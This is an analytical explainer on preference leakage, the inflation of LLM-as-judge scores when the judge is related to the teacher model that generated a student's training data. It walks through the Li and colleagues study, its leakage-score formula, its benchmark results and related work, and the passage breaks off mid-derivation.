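# Preference Leakage: Score Inflation When a Student Model's Teacher Is Related to Its Judge

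## What is preference leakage?

Preference leakage is a bias that inflates a language model's score when the model grading its answers is related to the model that wrote its training data. Developers commonly train a new model on text from a stronger one, and commonly use a strong model to grade the new model's answers. When the same model does both, or the two models are closely related, the grader tends to rate the new model higher than an equally skilled but unrelated grader would.

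Li, Sun and colleagues named the effect in *Preference Leakage*, which appeared as a preprint in February 2025 and later in the proceedings of ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Its main experiments use GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, models from 2024 that newer releases have since overtaken. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) uses the same phrase for an unrelated problem, in which an assistant's answers reflect a user's preferences where those preferences aren't relevant.

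### Why one model ends up doing both jobs

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark against a key, but there is no key for a request to draft a letter or plan a week of meals. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the wording that an answer shares with a reference text, and *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) notes that they do badly on tasks like story generation. Human experts do better, but they are expensive, and they are not always consistent or in agreement with each other.

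Chatbot Arena is a website that collects human verdicts in bulk by having visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) treats the site's ranking as the standard that an automatic test should approximate. It also rules the site out for developing models, because a team would have to pay for a new round of live human voting for every evaluation. An automatic judge is much cheaper, at 10 to 20 dollars per evaluated model on the common benchmarks, according to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024).

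Training data poses a similar problem. A model that has only learned to continue text from the internet needs many thousands of example answers before it follows instructions well, and a strong model can write them. Judging and writing training data both call for the best model available, so the same model often does both. Li and colleagues looked at three well-known benchmarks that used GPT-4 as the judge and found that each included models, such as Vicuna and Alpaca, that had been trained on the outputs of GPT-series models.

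### Teacher, student and judge

The main experiment in *Preference Leakage* follows this practice. Li and colleagues randomly sampled 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions, and had GPT-4o answer them. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on the prompts and answers. They then gave the trained model benchmark questions and had GPT-4o compare its answers with another model's.

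In this pipeline, GPT-4o is the teacher (the "data generator" in the original study) because its outputs are the training data. The Mistral model is the student. GPT-4o is also the judge, the model that scores answers or picks the better of two.

The student is trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which an optimiser adjusts its weights to make the example answer to each prompt more probable. When the example answers come from another model, this is a form of distillation, which means training a student on a teacher's outputs so that it acquires some of the teacher's behaviour. The student learns only from the text, which reflects both the teacher's knowledge and its style, such as how long its answers run, whether they open with a summary, and how often they use bullet points. SFT does not separate the two, so the student is trained to reproduce every feature that recurs across 30,000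 answers.

Two choices in the set-up isolate the relation between teacher and judge reasonably well. First, the team started from the pre-trained base version of Mistral, because the instruction-tuned version might already have learned from another model's outputs, giving the student an unrecorded extra teacher. Second, they chose students from outside the judges' families. They used Mistral 7B, then repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 14B. Both have different developers from GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama, so a judge's bias towards models of its own family would not raise these students' scores.

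Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B also served as teachers, answering the same 30,000 prompts. Each base model therefore produced three students that differ only in which teacher wrote their training answers.

### From verdicts to a win rate

In pairwise judging, the judge receives a question and two answers and picks the better one or, in some versions, declares a tie. Gu and colleagues report that model judges agree with people more closely in this format than when they score each answer. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers that model's answer, and a rate of 50% means the two models are level.

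*Preference Leakage* relies on two benchmarks of this type. AlpacaEval 2.0 consists of 805 instructions that resemble what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. For each instruction, the model under test and a fixed baseline model both write an answer, and the judge outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is the better one. Dubois and colleagues define the win rate of a model *m* over a baseline *b* as the average of those probabilities:

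$$\text{winrate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\,[\,f(z_m, z_b, x)\,]$$

Here *x* is an instruction, *z* is the answer from the model named by its subscript, and *f* is the judge's probability. In the standard set-up, GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge.

The same study shows how much surface features can change a win rate. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when the prompt asked it to be concise and 64.3% when the prompt asked for as much detail as possible. The study corrects for this with a regression that estimates how much of each verdict came from the difference in length and sets that part to zero, which narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction covers only length, so any preference the judge has for a certain layout or tone still affects the score, and a student can pick up both from its teacher.

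Arena-Hard has 500 harder questions. Li, Chiang and colleagues began with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, sorted them into about 4,000 topics, and had GPT-4 Turbo rate each prompt for qualities such as specificity and the need for expert knowledge. They discarded the low-rated material and sampled two prompts from each of 250 topics. The judge compares each answer with a strong baseline model's answer on a five-point scale. It makes each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. A statistical model then turns the 1,000 verdicts into a win rate. The resulting ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with the ranking from human votes. This is a good reason to use the benchmark, but the correlation across a whole leaderboard can be high even when a bias affects a few of the models on it.

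Arena-Hard instructs the judge to write its own solution before it compares the two answers. A student that learned from the judge will often have produced an answer similar to that solution in content and perhaps in form.

Li and colleagues changed both benchmarks in one way, by comparing their student models with each other instead of with a fixed baseline. A Mistral model taught by GPT-4o was thus compared with a Mistral model taught by Gemini on the same questions.

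### The formal definition

The definition has three parts: a teacher $M_G$, a student $M_S$ that learned from the teacher's outputs, and a judge $M_J$ that gives a score $S_{M_J}(y|x)$ to an answer *y* to a prompt *x*. Li and colleagues write $M_G \sim_{rel} M_J$ when teacher and judge are related. Preference leakage occurs when

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y_S}\big[S_{M_J}(y_S|x)\;\big|\;M_G \sim_{rel} M_J\big] \;>\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y_S}\big[S_{M_{J'}}(y_S|x)\;\big|\;M_G \not\sim_{rel} M_{J'}\big]$$

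where $y_S$ stands for the student's answers and $M_{J'}$ is a second judge with no relation to the teacher. In words: take the student's answers to many prompts, have both judges score them, and average. The related judge's average is higher. Student and answers stay the same on both sides of the inequality, and only the judge changes.

The text accompanying the inequality requires the unrelated judge to be comparable to the related one in its ability to assess quality. Without that condition, the inequality can hold even when the related judge shows no favouritism. Suppose GPT-4o's student has learned to handle awkward edge cases in code. If the related judge gives credit for this and a weaker unrelated judge misses it, the related judge's average will be higher, as the inequality requires, but the higher score will be the right one. Conversely, a more capable unrelated judge may give so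 much credit for real merits that its scores hide the related judge's favouritism.

In the study's AlpacaEval 2.0 results, GPT-4o preferred the Mistral student taught by GPT-4o to the one taught by Gemini in 55.1% of comparisons, while Gemini 1.5 Flash preferred the GPT-4o-taught student in 36.8%. Preference leakage could explain the gap, but so could one model being the better judge of these answers. Gemini isn't a neutral judge either, since it may favour the student it taught. Finding out which judge is less accurate requires an outside reference, such as human ratings of the same answers or a third judge of known quality with no tie to either teacher.

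The definition also includes a claim about the cause. Li and colleagues say the related judge favours the student's answers partly because they show "spurious features", such as style, format and wording, that the student inherited from the teacher and that the judge is predisposed to favour. This claim needs separate evidence from the inequality, because an experiment can show that a related judge gives higher scores without showing whether these features explain them.

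### Three kinds of relatedness

In the simplest case, the teacher and the judge are the same model. For example, if GPT-4o writes the training answers and also judges the student, whatever regularities shape its writing are also present in its grading.

In an inheritance relationship, either the teacher descends from the judge or the judge descends from the teacher. The descendant may be a further fine-tuned version of the other model, or a separate base model trained on the other's outputs. Li and colleagues tested a case in which the teacher descends from the judge. They trained a first Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers, then trained a second on the first model's answers. GPT-4o judged the second model, though it had written none of that model's training data. A developer could unknowingly create the same situation by distilling from an open model that was itself distilled from the judge.

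The teacher and judge may also belong to the same model family, as when GPT-4o teaches and GPT-4 Turbo judges, or Gemini 1.5 Flash teaches and Gemini 1.5 Pro judges. Models in a family typically have a common architecture and largely overlapping pre-training data, which would give them similar preferences. This is the loosest of the categories. Most developers do not disclose their training data, so outsiders often have little more than the product name to tell how much two models have in common. The name can also mislead, since GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o are both called GPT, but the study puts them in separate series within one family because their architecture and data probably differ more than those of models in the same series.

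In all three cases the relation holds between the teacher and the judge. The student's own ancestry does not enter into it.

### Self-preference and test-set contamination

Preference leakage is most closely related to self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text that it wrote. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own, and every model favoured its own. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and the quality of the answers did not explain the difference.

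When GPT-4o judges the Mistral students, it wrote neither of the answers it is comparing. Any advantage must come from habits that a student learned from its training data and repeats in its new answers. Leaderboard organisers can remove self-preference by barring a judge from scoring its own answers, which only requires knowing which model wrote each answer. That rule doesn't stop a judge from scoring its students' answers, and a student's name may not show where its training data came from.

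A related effect appears in newer models. *RankJudge* (2026) is a benchmark that ranks models by how well they judge model-written conversations. When GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations, it ranked 2nd of 21 judges and Opus 4.7 ranked 11th. When Opus 4.7 wrote them, it rose to 3rd and GPT-5.5 fell to 7th. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times, although it wrote neither set. The result suggests that the relationship between a text's writer and its judge still matters for 2026 models. The experiment doesn't test preference leakage, because it has no student model and no training step.

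Preference leakage is named by analogy with test-set contamination, in which benchmark questions or answers appear in a model's training data. In preference leakage, the judge's preferences enter the training data instead, so it can occur even when the training prompts don't overlap with the test. A student that has memorised test items answers them better, so any competent judge will give it a higher score. Preference leakage may raise a student's score without improving its answers, and the size of the gain depends on the judge.

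## How is preference leakage measured, and how large is it?

To measure preference leakage, Li and colleagues have two judges compare the same answers from two students, one taught by each judge, and measure how far the judges disagree. They use two judges because a single judge may prefer its own student for writing better answers. In their main experiment, the disagreement is about 18 percentage points for some pairs of judges and close to zero for others.

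### Six students and three judges

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each served as both teacher and judge. Training Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B separately on each teacher's answers produced six students. Each student was trained on its teacher's 30,000 answers for three passes. Examples were cut off at 1,024 tokens, or about 750 English words, so training left out the ends of the longest answers.

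The team then paired students that shared a base model: GPT-4o's student against Gemini's, GPT-4o's against Llama's, and Llama's against Gemini's. All three judges compared every pair on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

### The preference leakage score

The preference leakage score (PLS) combines the verdicts of two judges on the two students that they taught. Write WR(*i*, *j*) for the win rate that the student of teacher *i* receives when model *j* is the judge. Each student has two such win rates, one from its own teacher and one from the other student's teacher. Their average is

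$$\text{AVG}(i,j) = \frac{\text{WR}(i,i) + \text{WR}(i,j)}{2}$$

and the score is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{WR}(i,i) - \text{AVG}(i,j)}{\text{AVG}(i,j)} + \frac{\text{WR}(j,j) - \text{AVG}(j,i)}{\text{AVG}(j,i)}\right)$$

Each fraction is the amount by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds that student's average, as a proportion of the average. The score is the mean of the two fractions. It is positive when each judge is, on the whole, more generous to its own student than the other judge is. (In the first version of the preprint, Li and colleagues defined the subscripts the other way round. The later version's worked example follows the order given here.)

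That worked example uses the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini on AlpacaEval 2.0. GPT-4o's student won 55.1% of comparisons when GPT-4o judged and 36.8% when Gemini judged, an average of 45.95%. Its win rate under GPT-4o is 9.15 points above that average, or 19.9% of the average. Gemini's student won 63.2% under Gemini and 44.9% under GPT-4o, an average of 54.05%. Its win rate under Gemini is also 9.15 points above its average, or 16.9% of the average. The mean of 19.9% and 16.9% is 18.4%, the published score.

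The 9.15 points appear twice because AlpacaEval 2.0 has no ties, so whatever one student gains the other loses. This allows a simpler formula. Let *a* be the first student's win rate under its own teacher, *b* its win rate under the other judge, and *m* the mean of the two. The second student's win rates are then 1 − *b* under its own teacher and 1 − *a* under the other judge, with a mean of 1 − *m*. Substituting these into the definition gives

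$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a-b}{2m} + \frac{a-b}{2(1-m)}\right) = \frac{a-b}{4m(1-m)}$$

If the students are evenly matched, *m* is close to 0.5 and the denominator is close to 1, so the score is close to the gap between the two judges' win rates for one student. In the worked example, the gap is 18.3 points and the score is 18.4%.

This gap combines the effects of both judges, so it doesn't measure how much either one inflates its own student's win rate. If the fair win rate lay halfway between the two judges' figures, each judge would be adding about 9 points to its own student's result. That is enough to change the ranking of two similar models, but much less than the 41-point swing that Dubois and colleagues produced by asking GPT-4 Turbo for concise or detailed answers.

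The denominator shrinks when one student is clearly stronger, so the same gap gives a higher score. A 10-point gap gives a score of 11.9% when *m* is 0.7 and 27.8% when *m* is 0.9. If one judge never prefers a certain student and the other prefers it in 1% of comparisons, the score is about 50%, even though the two judges almost completely agree.

None of the published pairs is that uneven, but the denominator affects their order. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama and Gemini differ by 16.9 points on their Mistral students, while GPT-4o and Gemini differ by 18.3. Llama and Gemini still have the higher score, at 19.8%, because Gemini's student beats Llama's under both judges.

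### Results for six pairs of judges

Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another 2024 model, which made three more pairs. The table gives all the scores for when the teacher and judge are the same model.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Mistral 7B, average | Qwen 2.5 14B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 2.5 14B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Qwen 2.5 14B, average |
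|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% | 37.1% | 18.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 16.4% | 25.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 16.5% | 7.1% | 11.8% | 18.5% | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 12.2% | 8.6% | 10.4% | 13.0% | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
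| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −4.4% | −2.6% | −3.5% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.9% |

Eight of the twelve averages are above 10%. The six pairs rank in the same order for both base models, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of student. The three pairs that include Gemini have the highest averages, but the pair of GPT-4o and Claude also averages above 10%, so the effect isn't limited to Gemini. The other four averages, all from pairing Llama with GPT-4o or Claude, are near zero.

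### Ties raise the scores on Arena-Hard

Most of the clearly positive scores are higher on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval 2.0. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because Arena-Hard's questions are harder or its mix of question types is different. But the two benchmarks also treat ties differently, which has a large effect on the formula's result.

An Arena-Hard judge can declare a tie, and the published scores count a tie as a win for neither student. When GPT-4o judged the Mistral students on Arena-Hard, it gave 38.4% of comparisons to its own student and 27.0% to Gemini's, and called the other 34.6% ties. Gemini gave 42.0% to its own student and 18.2% to GPT-4o's, with 39.8% ties. Averaged over the two judges, the win rate is 28.3% for GPT-4o's student and 34.5% for Gemini's. Both averages would be near 50% without ties. The preference leakage formula divides by these smaller averages,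 which raises the score to 28.7%.

A common alternative is to count a tie as half a win for each side. AlpacaEval 2.0 does this in effect, because a judge with no preference outputs a probability of one half. Applying the same rule to the Arena-Hard verdicts makes the benchmarks easier to compare:

| Base model | Teachers and judges | Arena-Hard, as published | Arena-Hard, ties as half wins | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
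|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 17.7% | 18.4% |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 5.9% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 37.1% | 25.6% | 18.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | 1.0% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 25.4% | 18.1% | 18.4% |

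Across these six rows, the Arena-Hard average falls from 17.3% to 12.9%, and the AlpacaEval 2.0 average is about 13%. How ties are treated is therefore enough to explain the overall difference between the benchmarks. It doesn't explain every row, since Llama's and Gemini's judgments of the Mistral students still differ much more on AlpacaEval 2.0 than on Arena-Hard.

Ties can also hide a disagreement between the judges. For the Qwen students of GPT-4o and Llama, the published Arena-Hard score is only 1.0%, but it rises to 8.5% when ties count as half wins. GPT-4o declared ties in 29.6% of these comparisons and Llama in 51.8%, so GPT-4o awarded more wins to both students. The published score averages +19.1% for GPT-4o's student and −17.1% for Llama's, which nearly cancel.

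### How stable the scores are

Li and colleagues ran the Mistral experiment three times. The GPT-4o and Gemini pair had an average leakage score of 28.7% on Arena-Hard and 19.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the Llama and Gemini pair averaged 12.9% and 19.9%. The standard deviations are all below 1.2 points, so chance variation between runs is small next to these scores. They don't specify whether they trained new students for each run or only repeated the judging. If they only repeated the judging, the standard deviations leave out any variation from training.

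The results of the repeated runs also appear to contain a misprint. The mean for GPT-4o and Llama on Arena-Hard is listed as 0.50% with a variance of 0.91, but three runs with those values can't include the −1.5% in the main results. Three runs with a mean of −0.50% could, so a minus sign may be missing, though this matters little because both means are near zero.

The wording of the judge's instructions matters more. When the team rewrote the prompts for both benchmarks and judged the Mistral students again, the AlpacaEval 2.0 scores changed by less than 3 points:

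| Teachers and judges | AlpacaEval 2.0, original prompt | AlpacaEval 2.0, reworded | Arena-Hard, original prompt | Arena-Hard, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 18.4% | 16.5% | 28.7% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | 1.4% | −1.2% | −1.5% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 19.8% | 17.9% | 13.1% | 15.8% |

On Arena-Hard, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair rose by 10 points when the prompt changed. A new prompt may make a judge more or less likely to declare a tie, and that alone would change the score. The positive pairs stayed positive under both prompts, so the disagreement seems real, but its size on Arena-Hard is much less certain than the variation between runs suggests.

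The team used a bootstrap to test whether the result could be due to the choice of questions. They drew 500 questions at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and recalculated the score. They did this 10,000 times to estimate how much the score would vary with a different selection of similar questions. On Arena-Hard, the scores for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair and the Llama and Gemini pair were significantly above zero with both base models, but the scores for the GPT-4o and Llama pair were not. A significant result means that the judges' disagreement is unlikely to be an accident of the question set, but it doesn't show what caused the disagreement.

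Some of the scores in the bootstrap results differ from the main results. With Mistral students, the score for Llama and Gemini is 13.1% in the main results and 7.4% in the bootstrap results. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the published verdicts suggest that the bootstrap scores are the gap between the two judges' win rates for the same student, with ties discarded. Llama's student wins 20.9% of its untied comparisons when Llama judges and 13.4% when Gemini judges, a gap of 7.4 points. The same calculation gives 28.5 for GPT-4o and Gemini and −1.1 for GPT-4o and Llama, and both match the bootstrap scores.

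So the bootstrap for Mistral probably used the plain gap in win rates, without ties, instead of the published formula. The Qwen figures don't fit this explanation, because for Llama and Gemini the plain gap would be 17.6 points, but the bootstrap gives 26.3%, closer to the 25.4% in the main results. The two halves of the bootstrap seem to use different calculations, so they are more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size.

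### A test in Chinese, and newer models

To test another language, the team had GPT-4o and Gemini write training answers in Chinese to instructions from the MOSS collection. They trained Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model, and tested on Chinese versions of the two benchmarks. The preference leakage score was 12.3% on AlpacaEval and 51.8% on Arena-Hard, compared with 17.4% and 33.9% for the same base model in English.

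The effect therefore isn't limited to English, but the experiment doesn't show that it is stronger in Chinese. The score was higher in Chinese on one benchmark and lower on the other, and the training instructions changed along with the language. In addition, the 51.8% comes from Arena-Hard, where how ties are treated and how the prompt is worded affect the score most.

The newest student in the study is Qwen3, and the newest judge is Gemini 2.0, which replaced Gemini 1.5 in a late experiment on writing style because the older model was no longer available. Before the team altered any answers, the scores in that experiment were 17.5% for GPT and Gemini, 18.8% for Llama and Gemini, and 2.3% for GPT and Llama. These are close to the original AlpacaEval 2.0 results, so the pattern held with a slightly later judge. The study has no scores for the judges that developers use in 2026.

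### Why Llama's pairs score near zero

Preference leakage should make GPT-4o and Llama each favour their own student, but the score for this pair is near zero. GPT-4o's scores are clearly positive when it is paired with Gemini or Claude. The AlpacaEval 2.0 verdicts from all three judges help explain the difference. Each figure in this table is the win rate of the first student named in the row.

| Base model | Students compared | GPT-4o judging | Llama 3.3 judging | Gemini 1.5 judging |
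|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o's against Gemini's | 55.1% | 49.5% | 36.8% |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o's against Llama's | 61.6% | 60.3% | 65.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama's against Gemini's | 43.1% | 39.5% | 22.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o's against Gemini's | 57.8% | 52.4% | 39.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o's against Llama's | 61.5% | 59.3% | 63.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama's against Gemini's | 50.1% | 42.9% | 26.2% |

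GPT-4o rates Llama's students more favourably than Llama does. Llama's Mistral student won 43.1% of comparisons with Gemini's Mistral student when GPT-4o judged, and 39.5% when Llama judged. The difference is larger for the Qwen students, at 50.1% and 42.9%. If GPT-4o favours the writing style of Llama's students, this would offset any bias towards its own students, and the score for the GPT-4o and Llama pair would be near zero.

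Li and colleagues gave this explanation in the first version of the preprint, but the published version leaves it out. They argued that GPT-4o's preference for Llama models extends to the students of those models. Their evidence came from MT-Bench, a benchmark with verdicts from both people and GPT-4. GPT-4 preferred Llama 2 to a group of other models in 79.5% of comparisons, compared with 73.6% for people. Against an early Claude model, the figures were 79.8% and 76.2%.

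This is weak support. The differences are only a few points. Part of the first difference arises because GPT-4 declared fewer ties than people did, which also slightly raised the other models' share of wins. The comparison also involves GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are older than the models in the main experiment.

Another possibility is that Llama and GPT-4o have similar preferences. In all six rows of the table, Llama's figure is closer to GPT-4o's than to Gemini's. The score measures only disagreement between judges, so a preference they share cancels out. If GPT-4o and Llama equally overrate a layout that GPT-4o's student has picked up, both will give that student too many wins, but the score will still be zero. A score near zero therefore doesn't prove that either judge is fair.

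There is less evidence about Llama and Claude, because the study reports their scores but not the verdicts behind them. Llama may favour its own students only slightly, but this would explain only half of the result, since Claude would still have to judge Llama's students more leniently than GPT-4o's or Gemini's.

### Which of the two judges is biased?

Nobody can tell from the score alone how much of the bias comes from each judge. In the worked example, the score is 18.4% whether the bias is all GPT-4o's or all Gemini's. It is all GPT-4o's if a fair judge would have given GPT-4o's student 36.8%, as Gemini did, and all Gemini's if a fair judge would have given it 55.1%, as GPT-4o did.

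Llama, the third judge, taught neither student, so its verdicts offer a rough check. It gave GPT-4o's Mistral student a 49.5% win rate against Gemini's. GPT-4o's figure is 5.6 points higher, and Gemini's is 12.7 points lower. By this standard, both judges favour their own student, and Gemini accounts for about two thirds of the gap between their figures. The differences are nearly the same for the Qwen students, at 5.4 points for GPT-4o and 13.1 for Gemini.

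The result for Llama and Gemini is more lopsided. GPT-4o, the outside judge for this pair, gave Llama's Mistral student 43.1%. Gemini gave that student 22.6%, or 20.5 points less. Llama also scored its own student lower than GPT-4o did, at 39.5%, a difference of 3.6 points. The published score of 19.8% could come entirely from Gemini, even though the formula takes a contribution from both judges. The same holds for the Qwen students, where Gemini was 23.9 points below GPT-4o and Llama was 7.2 points below.

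Gemini is the outside judge for the GPT-4o and Llama pair. Llama scored its own Mistral student 5.5 points higher than Gemini did, while GPT-4o scored its own student 4.2 points lower than Gemini did. These differences nearly cancel, so the pair's score is only 1.4%.

An outside model's judgments aren't necessarily right, though. If GPT-4o and Llama favor similar writing and Gemini favors something different, Gemini will look biased whenever either of the other two is the standard. Determining which model's judgments are right requires evidence from outside this group, such as the human labels the team collected for 100 of the questions.

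### The missing comparison between teachers

Even if the biased judge were known, it would still be unclear how much of the disagreement comes from training one model on another's answers. GPT-4o and Gemini may already judge answers by different standards. For example, one might write brief answers and score them higher, while the other does the same with thorough ones. Their scores would then differ on brief and thorough answers from any source, including people and models that neither of them taught.

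A useful baseline would be to calculate PLS with the teachers in place of the students. GPT-4o and Gemini would answer the benchmark questions themselves, and each would then compare the two sets of answers. The score would show how far the judges disagree about the teachers' own writing, before any student has learned to imitate it. Li and colleagues report no such score for any pair.

How to interpret the 18.4% depends on how the teachers' own answers score. If they scored around 40%, the students would show a little under half of the original disagreement, so training would pass on a weakened form of self-preference. A score near 18% would suggest that training passes on the disagreement almost intact. If the teachers scored near zero, the idea that students inherit what their judges like would be doubtful, because there would be no disagreement to inherit.

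The teacher baseline still wouldn't separate a judge's preference for its own writing from a general preference that its writing happens to satisfy. That would require another control, in which both judges compare students of unrelated teachers, some of which write briefly and some at length. If Gemini favoured a brief student of Claude's as strongly as it favours its own student, a preference for brevity would be enough to explain the result without any effect from Gemini's relation to its student.

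The teacher baseline would have added little work to the main experiment, since it needs no training and only a few thousand extra model calls. Running it now requires new teachers, students and judges because Gemini 1.5 is no longer available.

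## How does it change with the relation between teacher and judge and the amount of synthetic data?

If relatedness causes two judges to disagree about each other's students, the disagreement should shrink when the teacher and judge are less closely related, or when the teacher's answers make up less of the training data. Li and colleagues tested both predictions, and the scores mostly move in the expected direction. But the test of relatedness is hard to interpret because the less closely related judges were also weaker judges.

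### Five relations between teacher and judge

To limit costs, Li and colleagues tested only Mistral 7B students, one in GPT-4o's line and one in Gemini 1.5 Flash's. This pair had the highest average preference leakage score (PLS) of the three Mistral pairs in the main experiment, so it left the most room for a decline. The table gives the PLS for each relation.

| Relation | Teachers | Judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
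|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same instructions | Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different instructions | Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
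| Same family, different series | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

The inheritance rows change the students' training data and keep the same judges, while the family rows change the judges and keep the same training data. The rows therefore don't form a single scale, and each group is best compared with the first row separately.

### The preference survives a second generation

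In the inheritance test, a Mistral student of GPT-4o taught a second Mistral model, which GPT-4o then judged. Calculating the score requires two students, so the team presumably did the same with Gemini.

In one version, the new teacher answered the same instructions it had learned from. It had gone through GPT-4o's answers to them three times, so it may have memorised some of the text and passed on near-copies. In the other version, it answered an equal number of different instructions from UltraFeedback, for which it had no answers to copy. The average score was no lower in this second version, at 22.3% compared with 19.3% in the first, so the second student probably picked up general writing habits rather than passages from GPT-4o's answers.

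For this pair, there is no good evidence that an extra generation weakens the effect. Both averages are slightly below the 23.6% for the same model, but only because the score on Arena-Hard fell from 28.7% to about 18%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, it rose from 18.4% to 20.7% and 26.3%. The 28.7% drops to 17.7% when ties count as half wins. The study doesn't report how often the judges declared ties for the second-generation students, so their scores can't be adjusted in the same way.

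The rise on AlpacaEval 2.0 may be chance, since the team doesn't report repeated runs for this experiment. It may also occur because Mistral 7B can copy GPT-4o's layout and tone more easily than its knowledge. Its answers would then be less accurate than GPT-4o's but nearly the same in style, and a student trained on them would have little besides that style to learn.

Li and colleagues didn't test the opposite case, in which the judge is derived from the teacher. That case matters to anyone who trains a small judge on a large model's outputs and then uses that judge to evaluate the large model's students.

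### Looser relatives, and weaker judges

The score falls much further when the judge is a different model from the teacher's family. It averages 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges, but only 2.8% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Li and colleagues attribute the lower average to bigger differences in architecture and training data between model series.

The first drop probably isn't due to the replacement judges being less capable, since GPT-4 Turbo is AlpacaEval 2.0's standard judge and Gemini 1.5 Pro is a larger model than Flash. But it could still be due to something other than the more distant relation between teacher and judge. With Llama as the outside judge, Gemini 1.5 Flash accounted for about two thirds of the original disagreement over these students. If Flash's judgments were simply unusual, replacing it with almost any other judge would lower the score, whether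 or not the new judge was a Gemini model.

Ability is a more serious problem in the last row. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are older and weaker models, and a weak judge makes more arbitrary choices. If both judges picked a winner at random in half of all comparisons, their win rates would move halfway towards 50% and the gap between them would halve, even if their preferences were as strong as before.

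For random choice to explain the whole drop from 7.6% to 2.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, the older judges would have to pick at random in about 70% of the comparisons that the newer ones decided based on the answers. That is a large share, but a weak judge may also have different standards. It might, for example, give more weight to length and less to the features that GPT-4o's student learned. Li and colleagues could have separated the effect of being related to the student from the effect of the judge's ability by having GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro teach students of their own and then judge them. A high score would have shown that weak judges can still favour their own students.

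The table also lacks a row for judges related to neither teacher. Llama 3.3 is one such judge, and its AlpacaEval 2.0 verdicts on the original students differed from GPT-4o's by 5.6 points and from Gemini's by 12.7. A score of 2 or 3% is therefore no larger than the ordinary disagreement between two judges, and it may not reflect the relation between teacher and judge at all.

### Same-family preference without a student

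In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied family relationships between a judge and the model that wrote the answers, with no student model in between. Models from four open families released in 2024 (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) answered 194 prompts. A judge from each family compared all six pairings of the families' answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge scored its own text.

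Awuni and colleagues tested whether Qwen's answers did better with the Qwen judge than with the other three judges. Every judge saw the same answers, so differences in their strength cancel out. Testing only whether the Qwen judge prefers Qwen's answers to those of other families would not isolate bias, because Qwen's answers were the strongest in this group and a fair judge would prefer them too.

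The algebra shows why. Let *P*(*j*, *c*) be the average share of a comparison that the judge from family *j* gives to answers from family *c*. It has three parts:

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

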